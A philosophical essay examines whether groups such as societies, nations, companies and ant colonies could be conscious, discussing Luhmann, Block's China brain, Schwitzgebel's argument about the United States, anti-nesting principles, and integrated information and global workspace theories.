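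A court's ruling against a company is a communication. Its information is that the company is liable, its utterance is the published judgment, and lawyers understand it as settling the case. Other legal communications, including the statute that set up the court, give the ruling its legal force. If the judge had expressed the same opinion at dinner, the company would not have had to pay. The ruling depends on earlier ones and makes later ones possible, and Luhmann thinks the legal system reproduces itself in this way.

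The legal system also has to take account of things outside it. A meteorologist can tell the court how strong the wind was, but only the law determines whether that affects the company's liability. According to Whitaker, Luhmann calls this combination "normative closure" and "cognitive openness".

The judge may have pitied the widow, or had a headache throughout the hearing. These experiences may have influenced what she wrote, but they do not become part of the law. She may also have intended the ruling to apply only to ships. If later courts read it as covering coaches, and others follow them, that reading becomes the law regardless of her intention. This is a good reason to think one cannot describe the law just by listing what individual lawyers have in mind.

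### Communication without experience

Luhmann writes that communications "are not 'living' units, they are not 'conscious' units" (quoted in *Extracts from Luhmann*). That alone would not show that society lacks experience, because a brain is conscious even though a single neuron presumably is not. But Luhmann also assigns consciousness to minds, which he treats as a separate kind of system outside society.

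In *Funktionen des Bewusstseins in sozialen Systemen*, Stichweh finds that Luhmann, in his account of minds, distinguishes consciousness directed at objects from consciousness as lived experience. When a city mourns, the grief is in its residents' minds, while the speeches, obituaries and letters of condolence in which people communicate about it belong to society.

The best-known theory of society as an autopoietic system therefore does not support the idea of group experience. Luhmann accepts premise (1) for societies, in his own sense of "autopoietic", but he separates autopoiesis from life, so Maturana's reason for premise (2), that living systems are cognitive, no longer applies. A nation might still have experience because of its functional organization, but that would need an independent argument.

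Luhmann writes that social systems observe, which *Sistemas, sociología y constructivismo en el debate entre Maturana y Luhmann* identifies as a central difference between him and Maturana. He uses "observe" to mean drawing a distinction and indicating one side of it. A court does this when it classes a contract as void, and it could do so without having any subjective experience.

Other writers have built on Luhmann's approach to argue that social systems literally have cognition. *Social systems* defends this view by redefining complexity and adaptiveness. The view may be right, since groups can store information and correct mistakes in ways no single member could. But this would support at most premise (2), and the argument would still need premise (3), that whatever is cognitive has experience.

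### Who produces a communication?

Mingers has criticized Luhmann's theory by asking who produces a communication and where the system's boundary lies. Maturana also raised the first problem, objecting that communications presuppose people who communicate. For example, a judge wrote the ferry ruling after reading the barge ruling, listening to witnesses and thinking about the case.

Luhmann's defenders reply that a system can depend on something that is not part of it. Algae need sunlight, but the sun is not a component of algae. In the same way, they argue, communication needs minds, which belong to its environment. Luhmann also distinguishes autopoiesis from causation. In his theory, calling the law autopoietic means that legal operations lead to further legal operations. Other concepts, including structural coupling, are needed to explain how this happens.

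The reply shows that society need not contain everything it depends on, but it does not fully answer the question about production. In chess, earlier moves determine which moves are legal next and may explain why a good player chooses one of them, but a player still has to move the piece. An enzyme, by contrast, takes part physically in making a lipid. When Luhmann says that communications produce communications, he seems to mean that earlier ones make later ones possible and give them their meaning. This idea is useful in the study of law, but it describes a weaker kind of production than the one Maturana and Varela found in cells.

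*Foundations Of Niklas Luhmann's Theory Of Social Systems* (2005) objects that Luhmann's theory of meaning cannot coherently make the social domain autonomous. It also criticizes the theory of autopoiesis as purely descriptive and as implying that viruses are impossible. The criticism about viruses seems mistaken. A virus particle fails the six-point key, but this shows only that it is not autopoietic, and many non-autopoietic things exist.

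Systems theorists say that a social system's communications create its boundary, which is a boundary of meaning. For instance, courts decide which documents count as valid wills. Society as a whole includes all communications and excludes everything else, such as thoughts and digestion. This gives society a limit of some kind, but a set of events, such as all sneezes, can have a clear limit without having a part that encloses it. The six-point key requires boundary components that hold together by interacting with their neighbours, and it is hard to say what could count as the neighbour of a court ruling.

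*Social Autopoiesis?* (2014) uses the key as a test and calls for close observation of how a system's components produce one another, where they are and when they interact. This test would be hard to apply to Luhmann's communications. The ferry ruling, for example, has a date, but it is unclear whether it is in the courtroom, in the law reports or wherever a lawyer reads it.

Cadenas and Arnold (2015), in *The autopoiesis of social systems and its criticisms*, argue that extending the concept to societies is nevertheless justified. They reply to critics that researchers often develop a concept in ways its inventors never authorized. That is true, and Maturana's disapproval does not prove Luhmann wrong. But *Does Social Systems Theory Need a General Theory of Autopoiesis?* objects that it is unclear which concept of autopoiesis Cadenas and Arnold want to extend. This matters for the argument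 from self-production, because a reason for thinking that cells are cognitive may not apply to a system that shares only a more abstract property with them.

The systems theorist Milan Zeleny goes to the opposite extreme. In *Autopoiesis Applies to Social Systems Only*, he describes every self-producing organism as a society of interacting components. If a bacterium is a society of molecules, then some societies are autopoietic. But calling both a bacterium and a nation "societies" does not show that the nation is autopoietic.

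### Autonomy in face-to-face interaction

Di Paolo, who added adaptivity to the theory of autopoiesis, is also doubtful about treating societies as organisms. In *Overcoming Autopoiesis*, Di Paolo (2010) quotes G. K. Chesterton's remark that "because every man is a biped, fifty men are not a centipede". Chesterton was writing about the idea that societies can be ill. Doctors may disagree about what is wrong with a patient, but they broadly agree on what health would be. People who argue about what is wrong with a society often disagree about what a healthy society would be. A cell's need to keep itself going provides a standard for what is good or bad for it, but it is much less clear that a society has one apart from its members' interests.

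He and the philosopher Hanne De Jaegher had already proposed a more modest way to connect the enactive approach with social life. In *Participatory Sense-Making* (2007), they start from interactions between people rather than from whole societies. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor may both step to the same side, then both to the other. Each wants to get past, but their attempts keep the encounter going. De Jaegher and Di Paolo argue that an interaction can have a degree of autonomy because it can sustain itself for a time even when neither person intends it to.

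They count mutual influence as social interaction only if the people involved regulate their contact with each other and remain autonomous. If one man drags another down the corridor by his collar, the second man may no longer count as a participant. A conversation qualifies because each speaker adjusts to the other's pauses and interruptions, and can still change the subject or leave.

In "participatory sense-making", people coordinating in an interaction can change how each makes sense of things, and can arrive at meanings that none of them would have reached alone. A girl and her grandfather digging on a beach may find that they are building a harbour, though neither set out to. An explanation based only on what each had in mind beforehand would leave out how each responded to the other's digging.

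The girl and her grandfather make sense of the sand and enjoy the game, and each may enjoy it differently because the other is there. The interaction affects their experiences but need not be a third subject, and De Jaegher and Di Paolo do not claim that it has experience itself.

Even if autonomy and sense-making were enough for feeling, an interaction's autonomy would not show that it feels anything, because on Di Paolo's own account sense-making requires adaptive self-regulation. In the corridor, the two walkers do the regulating, and they are trying to end the encounter. The interaction does nothing to sustain itself, and it stops when one of them stands still and lets the other pass.

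## The argument that a nation could be conscious

A nation might have experience even if it does not produce itself. Materialists think that people have experience because of how matter is arranged in their bodies, especially in their brains. A nation is also a complicated arrangement of matter, and its members exchange messages much as neurons do. A materialist who thinks that nations have no experience should therefore be able to say what nations lack.

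### A billion people acting as one brain

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block used a similar comparison to attack functionalism. He began with a version of the view that describes a mind by a machine table, a list of rules that gives the output and next state for each combination of present state and input.

Block asks us to imagine a body that looks human but has a crew of little men in its hollow head. Nerves from the sense organs switch on lights, buttons work the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the current state. One man's only job is to press a certain button and change the card to "M" whenever the card reads "G" and a particular light comes on. If the crew includes a man for every rule in the machine table that describes you, the body will behave as you would.

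In the second version, the government of China persuades a billion citizens to do the little men's work for an hour. They communicate by two-way radio, and satellites display the current state where everyone can see it. The population and the artificial body then have the same functional organization as one person.

If pain is a state in the table, the whole system is in pain whenever it is in that state. But Block doubted that there was anything it was like to be the system, and so doubted that pain was such a state. He called this the Absent Qualia Argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). He did not claim that the intuition alone refuted functionalism, since such intuitions are "notoriously fallible".

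It may seem just as odd that grey, quivering brain tissue should feel anything, but Block answers that we have overwhelming reason to ignore this oddness because we know we have both brains and experiences. We have no such reason in the case of the little men. Their system was also designed to imitate a person, so its screams and winces are poor evidence of pain. He concludes that functionalists must give us a reason to believe their theory despite its bizarre consequence.

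The size of the population may weaken the intuition. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) discusses Paul and Patricia Churchland's reply that an adequate table would need at least as many little men as a 1 followed by thirty million zeros. The number is this large because the table needs a separate rule for every combination of inputs, and a hundred million receptors, each on or off, can combine in even more ways than that. Since nobody can picture such a crowd, we shouldn't be very confident about what it would or would not feel. The reply has less force if each person imitates a neuron instead of a rule, because about a hundred billion people would then be enough.

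### Rabbits, supersquids and antheads

Block's citizens have to stop what they are doing and imitate a brain. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that a real country may already do enough. By "the United States" he means a concrete thing, spread out in space, that has people among its parts. His question is whether it has a stream of experience over and above theirs. In condensed form, he argues that if materialism is true:

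- Rabbits have experience.
- Intelligent aliens who behaved much as people do would have experience, even if their bodies were very different from ours.
- They would still have it if their parts were scattered, or if they had colonies of insects in their heads instead of brains.
- Since rabbits have experience without being very clever, scattered or colonial beings need not be very clever to have it either.
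- The United States has the features that materialists usually take to explain why such beings have experience.
- So the United States probably has experience.

Schwitzgebel's scattered aliens are "supersquids", which live in the seas of a distant planet. A supersquid has a thousand tentacles, which contain most of its brain. Its nerves carry light, and the species has evolved the ability to detach its limbs, which keep exchanging signals as they roam. The detached limbs remain parts of one mind rather than thinking for themselves and reporting back later, and the supersquid says that it has a single stream of experience. Supersquids also write philosophy about consciousness, and one has learned English well enough to pass for human in conversation.

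Schwitzgebel imagines creatures called "antheads" that look like woolly mammoths but have heads and humps filled with ten million tiny insects. The antheads love Shakespeare's plays, although no single insect knows who he is. They think about ten times more slowly than people do, so talking to them takes patience. In his scenario, they settle on Earth, attend schools, join companies and win elections, and everyone except a few philosophers takes them to be conscious.

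As far as anyone knows, neither species exists, but a materialist theory about what produces experience should cover possible creatures as well as actual ones. Schwitzgebel adds that species like these may well exist in a large enough universe.

### What the United States has in common with them

Schwitzgebel begins with the amount of information that people exchange. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with an average of 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has only about 3 × 10⁸ people, but an eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells, and much of what Americans see is the work of other Americans. If he counts one eye per person and treats 1/300 of this stimulation as communication between people, he gets

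(3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸) ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴.

This matches the figure for the brain, but the calculation counts all the information transmitted, including repeats. When a million people watch the same football match, it counts the match a million times. A neuron also sends much the same signal to many others, so the comparison is reasonable but rough. Schwitzgebel accepts that quantity is not enough in any case, since an enormous computer download would presumably not produce any experience. The information also has to guide what the system does.

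Schwitzgebel suggests that the United States acts in ways that require at least as much intelligence as a hamster has. After al-Qaeda attacked New York, the public and many levels of government responded. The country's army goes around mountains, and its astronomers watch for asteroids. The country also monitors itself through the Census Bureau, which counts its people, and reports on itself through the State Department, which announces its position on foreign affairs.

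Schwitzgebel sees no clear reason why a country would have to be an organism to be conscious, since an android or a brain in a vat might be conscious without being one. He also argues that the United States may be an organism, because it feeds and defends itself and because countries can reproduce by splitting, as the United States split from Great Britain. His main argument does not depend on the United States being an organism, so it could succeed even if Varela was right that societies are not autopoietic.

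Schwitzgebel says he is not sure whether he has given grounds for believing that the United States is conscious, challenged materialists to find criteria that exclude it, or given a reason to distrust general theories of mind. He thinks he may have done all three to some extent.

### From clever aliens to a country

Schwitzgebel calls the refusal to attribute minds to things with scattered parts "contiguism", and compares it to racism and sexism. He seems right that distance does not matter in itself. Even Block saw nothing absurd in a person whose brain controlled their body by radio from somewhere else. If surgeons moved the two halves of your brain a metre apart and radio links carried every signal between them without delay, it is hard to see why the gap should affect what you feel.

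Distance can still be relevant because, outside science fiction, things that are far apart usually exchange less information than neighbouring brain cells do, and exchange it more slowly. Someone can doubt that a country has a mind because its parts are loosely connected, without being prejudiced against minds whose parts are physically separated.

The step from clever aliens to a country with the intelligence of a small mammal is harder to justify. We attribute experience to rabbits largely because their brains and nerves are like ours. We would attribute it to supersquids because they talked about their inner lives in ways we could not otherwise explain. The United States does not have a brain and nerves like ours, and it does not describe its inner life as a supersquid does. Someone could therefore accept that rabbits and supersquids are conscious and still have little reason to think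 that the United States is.

Schwitzgebel tries to bridge this gap with the "squidbit", an animal with detachable limbs that is about as intelligent as a rabbit. He argues that whatever justifies attributing experience to rabbits also justifies attributing it to squidbits. This is plausible, but partly because squidbits resemble the more intelligent supersquids, much as rabbits resemble people. The United States does not resemble any more intelligent being that is organized like a country and could describe its experience to us.

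Schwitzgebel could answer that this objection is about how we detect experience, whereas his argument is about what produces it. If flexible behaviour and complex information processing produce experience in a rabbit, they should produce it in a country too. The argument then depends on whether materialists have identified the right features, and they have not agreed on what those are. Schwitzgebel's own list is broad, but it might leave out something that rabbits and supersquids share and countries lack.

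### Whether the behaviour belongs to the country

When the State Department announces a position on a treaty, officials have drafted the statement and a spokesperson reads it out, and they all understand it. One could therefore say that the behaviour is theirs, and that "the United States announced" is only convenient shorthand.

Schwitzgebel replies that a country could have experience even if its behaviour could be fully explained in terms of its members. Many philosophers think that events in the brain can in principle explain everything a person does, but few of them conclude that people feel nothing. This is a good reply to the view that an explanation at a lower level always rules out a mind at a higher one.

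But a country's self-reports are much weaker evidence of consciousness than a supersquid's. One of Schwitzgebel's examples of self-representation is a resolution in which Congress declares that Americans hate tyranny and love apple pie. The members' own opinions about pie and about their voters are enough to explain the wording, so we would expect the same resolution whether or not the country itself had any feelings about pie. The individual insects in an anthead have no opinions about Shakespeare, so such opinions can't explain what the anthead says about him.

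The philosopher Fred Dretske raised a related objection in correspondence with Schwitzgebel. A column of mercury represents the temperature only because people use it as a thermometer, and calling it one does not make it conscious. Dretske thought that a country's representations also depend on the minds of others, so they are not the natural representations that a conscious being needs. Schwitzgebel points out that a thermometer's users are outside it, whereas citizens are parts of their country. If a thing's own parts give it a point of view, that point of view might not be borrowed in the way a thermometer's reading is.

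Daniel Dennett, another correspondent, objected that calling the country conscious is more misleading than false, because its behaviour is impoverished and its workings are so unlike ours. Schwitzgebel denies that the behaviour is impoverished, since the United States does more things than any person. He accepts that we should be cautious about describing what it feels. An angry country cannot feel blood rush to its head, and he doesn't claim to know what it would be like for a country to enforce an embargo.

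### The right kind of coordination

Andy Clark has argued that consciousness depends on fast, high-capacity synchrony of a kind found between neurons but not between a brain and its surroundings. A country also lacks this synchrony. Schwitzgebel replies that this requirement may hold for animals on Earth but be a poor general rule. If we met aliens the size of planets, whose parts took hours to signal to one another but who otherwise behaved as we do, it would be strange to deny that they had experience just because their signals were slow.

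David Chalmers suggested a different objection, without endorsing it, that the United States may be able to do complex things mainly because its people can, and only to a small extent because of how they interact. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with a mammoth-like body that two little people steer from inside its hump, talking constantly. They supply nearly all the intelligence, and their conversation only coordinates what they do. Such a creature plausibly has no experience of its own, and the United States could be like that on a larger scale.

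Schwitzgebel thinks the objection needs two risky claims. The first is that none of the country's relevant abilities arise mainly from interactions between people. This is hard to establish, because a country can do many things that nobody in it could do or even plan alone, such as supplying every town with bread. The second is that a being whose relevant abilities come mainly from its subsystems could not be conscious. But a rabbit's visual system might do most of the processing needed to spot a snake and then pass the result to the rest of the animal, and some theories of human consciousness describe the mind as working in a similar way. He adds that two people talking exchange little information compared with what three hundred million people do.

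These replies show that Chalmers's suggestion is incomplete, but it identifies a real difference between countries and antheads. Since an anthead's insects are individually dim, its intelligence has to come from their interactions. If every American became as dim as an insect, the United States would presumably stop responding to attacks and issuing statements. Schwitzgebel says that the insects could be as clever as people without affecting his argument, provided that the anthead's behaviour still emerged from the whole in roughly the same way. But the objection is that a country's behaviour may not emerge in that way. Schwitzgebel himself says that Chalmers's suggestion might be a start towards the criterion materialists need, if someone can develop it.

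### Anti-nesting principles

A materialist could also accept that the country is well organized but argue that it has no experience because its members are conscious. This argument relies on an anti-nesting principle, the claim that a conscious thing cannot have other conscious things as parts, or at least not in certain roles.

Hilary Putnam proposed an early anti-nesting rule in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), where he argued that pain is a functional state. He stipulated that no organism that can feel pain can be divided into parts that each have the kind of organization needed for pain. He wanted to rule out the possibility that a swarm of bees could feel pain as a single organism. Schwitzgebel objects that Putnam never explains why a swarm could not feel pain, so the condition looks like an unjustified exception to an otherwise simple theory. Integrated information theory also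 includes an anti-nesting rule, but for different reasons.

Block was skeptical that a nation could be conscious, but he thought this way of ruling it out failed. If the rule forbids any conscious part, it may imply that a pregnant woman cannot feel pain. He therefore considered a narrower rule, which forbids only conscious parts that play a crucial role in giving the whole its organization.

To test the narrower rule, Block imagined people smaller than electrons who build fleets of tiny spaceships and fly them to imitate the particles in ordinary carbon, oxygen and other elements. You settle nearby without knowing this, and eat the food and breathe the air. After a few years, most of your body consists of their ships, but your brain cells work just as before. Block thinks you would still feel pain, and this seems right. A body does not seem to lose its experience merely because small conscious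 beings inside it do necessary work.

François Kammerer answered Schwitzgebel in 2015 with a more careful principle, which Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, quotes in full. It applies to a whole whose organization would normally be enough for experience, and says that the whole lacks the experience if two conditions hold:

- (A) At least one part has a role that it can perform only by having conscious mental states about the whole.
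- (B) If no part performed a role of that kind, the whole would no longer have an organization sufficient for the experience.

A diplomat who defends the country's policy has to think about the country, and without people who think about it, the country could hardly have a foreign policy. The insects in an anthead don't need to think about the anthead, and the pilots in your body don't need to think about you. The principle can therefore rule out consciousness in the United States without ruling it out in antheads or Block's traveller. It also fits the ordinary view that a car and its driver don't form a second conscious being, since the driver's awareness explains where the car goes.

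Schwitzgebel first objects that the principle may not exclude every actual group. People might belong to some conscious group that they never think about. He also doubts that the principle excludes the United States in his sense, which might include its people, their computers and perhaps the air between them, but not its land or unharvested crops. When people talk about "the United States", they may mean the government or the territory. Kammerer could reply that a diplomat's thoughts about the country are close enough to his sense. But it would be odd if a country's experience depended on exactly what its citizens meant by its name.

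Another objection is that odd details inside a group's members could switch the group's experience on and off. Suppose Leo processes video from a deep-sea trench for a group that is conscious of what the cameras show. On Monday he has never heard of this group mind. On Tuesday he learns about it but carries on as usual. On Wednesday he is depressed and continues only because he feels obliged to the group. His thought about the group now seems necessary for his work, so by condition (A) the group would stop seeing the trench. On Thursday he feels better, and the group would see the trench again. The video and the group's reports about it stay the same throughout.

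Kammerer could respond that condition (A) refers to the nature of the role, and Leo's mood on Wednesday is not part of the role. Processing video does not generally require thinking about the group. But Schwitzgebel argues that a stricter reading may make the condition almost impossible to meet. Kammerer allows that something without experience could perform a complex role, so an unfeeling replacement might be able to do even the diplomat's job. If it could, the diplomat's role does not require conscious thoughts either. Kammerer would have to find a reading in between, and Schwitzgebel suspects that any such reading would allow other cases like Leo's.

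Schwitzgebel also suspects that the principle is ad hoc. Kammerer defends it on grounds of simplicity, arguing that we should not attribute consciousness to a thing when the mental states of other subjects explain its behaviour. Schwitzgebel replies that if we generally preferred explanations in terms of a thing's parts, we might have to stop attributing minds to humans too, since cells could in principle explain what people do. If the rule applies only to minds made of other minds, it needs a separate justification. Explanations in terms of a group are also sometimes simpler. An army may land on a particular beach because that beach offers the clearest route to the capital, and describing the motives of every general and private would take far longer.

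Kammerer's rule is less arbitrary than this suggests. We do not attribute stage fright to a trembling puppet, because we know that a puppeteer is moving it. But even if the rule is correct, it only establishes when we lack a reason to attribute experience. The puppeteer explains why the trembling is not evidence of fear, and other facts about wood and string make us confident that the puppet feels none. A materialist would need similar facts about countries to show that a country has no experience. Schwitzgebel nevertheless says he has not met a better defence of an anti-nesting principle.

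### Counting minds

If the United States has experience, Luxembourg, Microsoft and the state of Delaware might too, but it seems absurd to extend this to every small office. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, suggest that experience might fade gradually across such a series instead of stopping at a particular point.

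They develop the idea with an imaginary case inspired by Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*. A computer orbits a planet and is in constant contact with two hundred robots on the surface. If the computer does all the thinking and the robots only send it pictures, there is presumably one mind. If the robots think for themselves and exchange occasional messages with a computer that also thinks, there are presumably 201. The arrangement could also fall between these two. Suppose that sixteen robots judge that half the flowers in a field are blue, and four judge that 70 per cent are. The computer might go with the majority or take the weighted average, 54 per cent, and send the result back for the robots to combine with their own estimates. With enough of these exchanges, there may be no fact about whether many minds are conferring or one mind is consulting itself.

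Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, apply this idea to experience. They define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that occur together, as the taste of cake and the warmth of tea may. They consider a case from the philosopher Luke Roelofs in which someone joins two conscious brains one nerve connection at a time. Unless the number of subjects stays the same throughout, either one connection suddenly turns two subjects into one, or at some stage the number of subjects is not a definite whole number. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find the sudden change implausible because each connection makes so little difference.

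Many people find it inconceivable that there could be anything between one subject and two. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that these critics are attempting the impossible, because they try to imagine partly unified experiences as a single experience. This reasonably answers the complaint that we cannot picture such a case, but it does not show that such cases are possible. The argument that they are possible rests mainly on the gradual series, and it is only as strong as the assumption that experience depends on processes that can change by small degrees.

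If Schwitzgebel and Nelson are right, a materialist can attribute experience to the United States without identifying the smallest office that is conscious. But this is no reason to think that the United States has experience. In their example, the robots become more like a single mind as their thinking merges with the computer's. Americans still think and feel separately however often they phone one another, so the country is nearer the end of the series with many minds. Schwitzgebel and Nelson allow that a whole could have a mind in addition to its members' minds, but their examples of gradual merging don't particularly support this.

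### What a materialist would have to give up

A materialist can reject the conclusion by denying that anything is conscious, but this is at least as hard to believe as a conscious country. A less extreme reply is that consciousness requires language. But then dogs and human babies would feel nothing, and the United States might still count as conscious, because it issues statements and threats that affect what other countries do.

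The philosopher John Searle thinks that a conscious system must have the same causal powers as a brain. If that means having neurons, supersquids feel nothing, since their nerves carry light. Searle allows that very different materials might have the relevant powers, but he does not say which would. A materialist who agrees with him can deny that countries are conscious, but must give up the idea that the right organization is enough for experience, whatever a thing is made of. They must also explain what is special about neurons. Seth, a biological naturalist, suggests that life is part of the answer. But an anthead's insects and a country's citizens are also alive, so a biological naturalist would still have to say whether the anthead or country as a whole has the relevant properties of living things.

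Materialists who rely on fast synchrony, on Chalmers's suggestion or on an anti-nesting principle can still count rabbits and at least some of the aliens as conscious. But they have to accept that two beings could behave identically, and say the same things about their inner lives, even though only one of them was conscious. Schwitzgebel finds this hard to justify. However, a materialist need not think that behaviour settles whether a being is conscious, and Block's point that someone could design a system to imitate our screams is a good reason to doubt that it does.

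Accepting that the United States is conscious means giving up the common view that people can feel but the groups they form cannot. It also raises the question of whether ExxonMobil or an aircraft carrier is conscious and has rights, and Schwitzgebel says he worries about the moral implications. Some philosophers might welcome conscious groups, though, because they want to hold groups accountable. *What it might be like to be a group agent* considers an argument that groups cannot be accountable for what they do because they are not conscious. If accountability does require consciousness, anyone who wants to hold an oil company, as well as its directors, responsible for a spill has to show that the company is conscious.

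## What scientific theories of consciousness say about groups

Materialists disagree about whether a country could be conscious partly because they disagree about which features of a brain produce experience. Several scientific theories, developed mainly to explain human brains, try to identify those features. Most of them set conditions that a group could also meet. An ant colony, a company and a pond are useful test cases because they differ in how clever their members are and how closely those members work together.

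### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues hold that a physical system is conscious to the extent that it integrates information, which they measure with a quantity called Φ (phi). Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, explain the idea with the example of a digital camera. Its million light sensors, each on or off, can be in 2^1,000,000 combinations, so together they produce a great deal of information. But each sensor responds to its own part of the scene regardless of the others, so the information is not integrated and Φ is zero. Tononi and his colleagues think experience is integrated. Someone who sees a red triangle sees its shape and colour together, not a colourless triangle and a separate, shapeless patch of red.

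List gives a simplified way to calculate Φ, which he takes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson:

1. Divide the system into two parts, A and B.
2. Fix the state of A, set B at random, and measure how uncertain this makes A's next state.
3. Do the same with A and B swapped, and add the two results.
4. Repeat this for every way of dividing the system, and find the division across which the parts depend on each other least, allowing for their sizes. The total for that division is Φ.

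Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position. If someone sets the first at random, the second is equally likely to be on or off at the next step, which is one bit of uncertainty. The same is true if someone sets the second, so Φ is 2. If each switch instead reverses its own position at every step, neither affects the other and Φ is 0. If there are two copying pairs with no connection between them, each pair still has a Φ of 2, but the four switches together have a Φ of 0, because we can divide them into the two pairs without cutting any connection.

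The 2014 version of the theory cuts connections in only one direction at a time, so a system in which A affects B but B never affects A scores zero.

The theory has some support from neuroscience. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but does not seem to produce consciousness, and its parts appear to be much less integrated. Researchers have also found that stimulating a conscious person's brain with a magnetic pulse sets off a complex pattern of activity across the cortex. When consciousness fades, the response stays local or becomes uniform. These experiments measure the complexity of the response rather than Φ, and they show at most that integration accompanies consciousness in human brains.

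Aaronson has described a mathematically possible system that would have a very high Φ while doing only a difficult but mechanical calculation. It would show no sign of intelligence or purpose, and he does not think it is plausibly conscious. If he is right, integration is not enough for experience, though it may still be necessary.

### Overlapping subjects

Tononi and his colleagues also adopt an exclusion postulate, under which only the system with the most Φ is conscious when systems overlap. A singer's cortex, for example, is part of a brain, a body and a choir. If Φ is highest in the cortex, the cortex is conscious and the choir is not.

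Suppose Ana and Ben each have a Φ of 10, and the pair they form has a Φ of 0.5. There are two subjects, Ana and Ben. Now suppose an engineer joins their brains with so many fast connections that the pair's Φ rises to 12, while Ana's and Ben's stay at 10. The pair is now the only subject. Ana might still say she feels fine, but she would no longer have any subjective experience of her own.

Exclusion works as an anti-nesting principle, but it still allows a group to be conscious, depending on how the group's Φ compares with its members'. Oddly, this means that when the engineer's work raises the pair's Φ from 9.9 to 10.1, two subjects disappear and a new one replaces them. Schwitzgebel and Nelson found this kind of sudden change implausible. A supporter could compare it to water suddenly turning to ice, but freezing rearranges the water's molecules, and nothing so dramatic needs to happen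 in Ana's and Ben's brains.

Supporters of exclusion argue that every experience is definite, in that it includes some things and leaves out others. For example, Ana's experience includes her toothache but not Ben's view of the garden. That seems true, but it doesn't show that a larger subject could not experience both. *Anty-Nesting and Anty-Combination* (Roelofs, 2019) defends the opposite view, arguing that consciousness in ants would not rule out consciousness in their colony, or vice versa.

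Supporters of the theory still have a good reason to want a rule like this. Ana's cortex without any one of its neurons is also a highly integrated system. If every system with a high Φ were conscious, Ana's head would contain billions of subjects, each almost exactly like her.

### List's argument about companies

List uses integrated information theory to argue that companies, courts and states have little or no experience. He gives three reasons to expect such groups to have a low Φ, the theory's measure of integration. First, large organizations usually divide into fairly self-contained units. In a jam company, for example, the bottling plant depends much more on what happens inside it than on the export office. Second, List thinks the board of directors, the nearest thing a company has to a cortex, would stay fairly orderly if a random process replaced some of the directors, because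 of the others' good sense and the company's procedures. Third, much of a group's information processing takes place inside its members.

The argument about the board is the weakest. Φ depends on how much one part's behaviour varies with another's, and behaviour can vary a lot while remaining orderly. If four of nine directors made proposals at random, the other five might respond sensibly to each one, but their decisions would depend heavily on the proposals, and that dependence would count towards Φ. The other two reasons are more convincing, though List does not calculate Φ for any group. He judges that a group's Φ would not come close to that of a rat or a mouse.

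Integrated information theory's exclusion postulate, which says that only the system with the highest Φ among overlapping systems is conscious, provides an independent argument against a company being conscious. Even if the company had a substantial Φ, each employee's brain presumably has a higher one, so the employees would be conscious and the company would not.

Schwitzgebel cited the complex integration of information in the United States as evidence that the country is conscious. List replies that Schwitzgebel means "integration" in an informal sense, in which a country can be highly integrated while its Φ is low. The reply is fair and assumes only that a high Φ is necessary for much experience, so Aaronson's example does not affect it. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that List rejects group consciousness too quickly, because groups could in principle integrate information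 in the way consciousness may require. But List allows that a science-fiction group could have a high Φ. His claim is about existing organizations, and testing it would require measuring their Φ.

Such measurements are very hard to make. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, describes the current methods as computationally unfeasible in practice. One difficulty is the number of divisions to check. A system with *n* parts can be divided in two in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is 7 for four parts and about 6 × 10²⁹ for a hundred.

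### Ants and ponds

The biologists Friedman and Søvik (2019), by contrast, suggest in *The ant colony as a test for scientific theories of consciousness* that the theory counts an ant colony as a conscious entity. They note that a colony can solve problems through contacts between workers, and infer that its Φ is higher than that of the same workers kept apart.

Under integrated information theory, exclusion requires comparing the colony's Φ with that of each single ant, not with that of a collection of workers that never meet. Such workers do not affect one another, so their collective Φ is about zero, and almost any colony would exceed it. An ant's brain has a great many closely connected neurons, while ants mostly affect one another through brief touches and chemical trails. The colony's Φ could easily be far above that of the separate workers and still far below that of one ant.

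Under integrated information theory, a pond is probably a weaker candidate for consciousness than a colony. The snails at one end interact little with the duckweed at the other, so dividing the pond in two would lose little integration. Exclusion also counts against the pond, because a stickleback's brain is much more integrated than the pond is. Few members of a peat bog have brains, so a supporter of exclusion would have to compare the bog with single cells. Both may have little Φ, and nobody has measured either.

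### Broadcasting in a group

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. On his account, many specialized processes run in the brain at the same time, mostly unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a "workspace" that can hold only a little at once and makes its contents available to the rest of the system.

A company can have something similar. Suppose a customer of the jam company finds glass in a jar. Her complaint competes with reports from many other sources for limited space on the managing director's morning agenda. Once it is there, every department hears about it and uses the information. The plant stops the bottling line, the sales staff recall a batch and the lawyers look up the insurance. List accepts that the theory in principle permits group consciousness of this sort.

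An ant colony is a less clear case. When a worker releases an alarm chemical, its neighbours react and may alarm others, but the alarm spreads from ant to ant without passing through anything like the director's agenda. A supporter of the theory would have to decide whether it requires a central bottleneck or only that information becomes widely available. A pond has no obvious workspace on either reading. A drought affects everything in the pond, but that alone doesn't make it information that specialized processes use.

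List, following David Chalmers, objects that the theory does not explain why information in a workspace should come with experience. The theory may describe only what it takes to have information available for reasoning and action. If so, the company is aware of the glass in the sense that List already accepts for groups, and whether it has experience remains open.

### Self-representation and feedback

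According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. A person may see a step and avoid it without noticing that they saw it. On these theories, the seeing is conscious only if the person also represents it, for instance by having a thought about it. Some versions require an actual representation, and others require only that the person be disposed to form one.

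List sees no barrier to a group representing its own beliefs. The jam company might believe that its lids are airtight, and its internal auditors might report that this belief rests on a single test from 2019. If the company then uses the report to decide how far to trust the belief, it has a representation of one of its own beliefs. An employee thinking "we believe the lids are airtight" isn't enough, since that thought may belong only to the employee.

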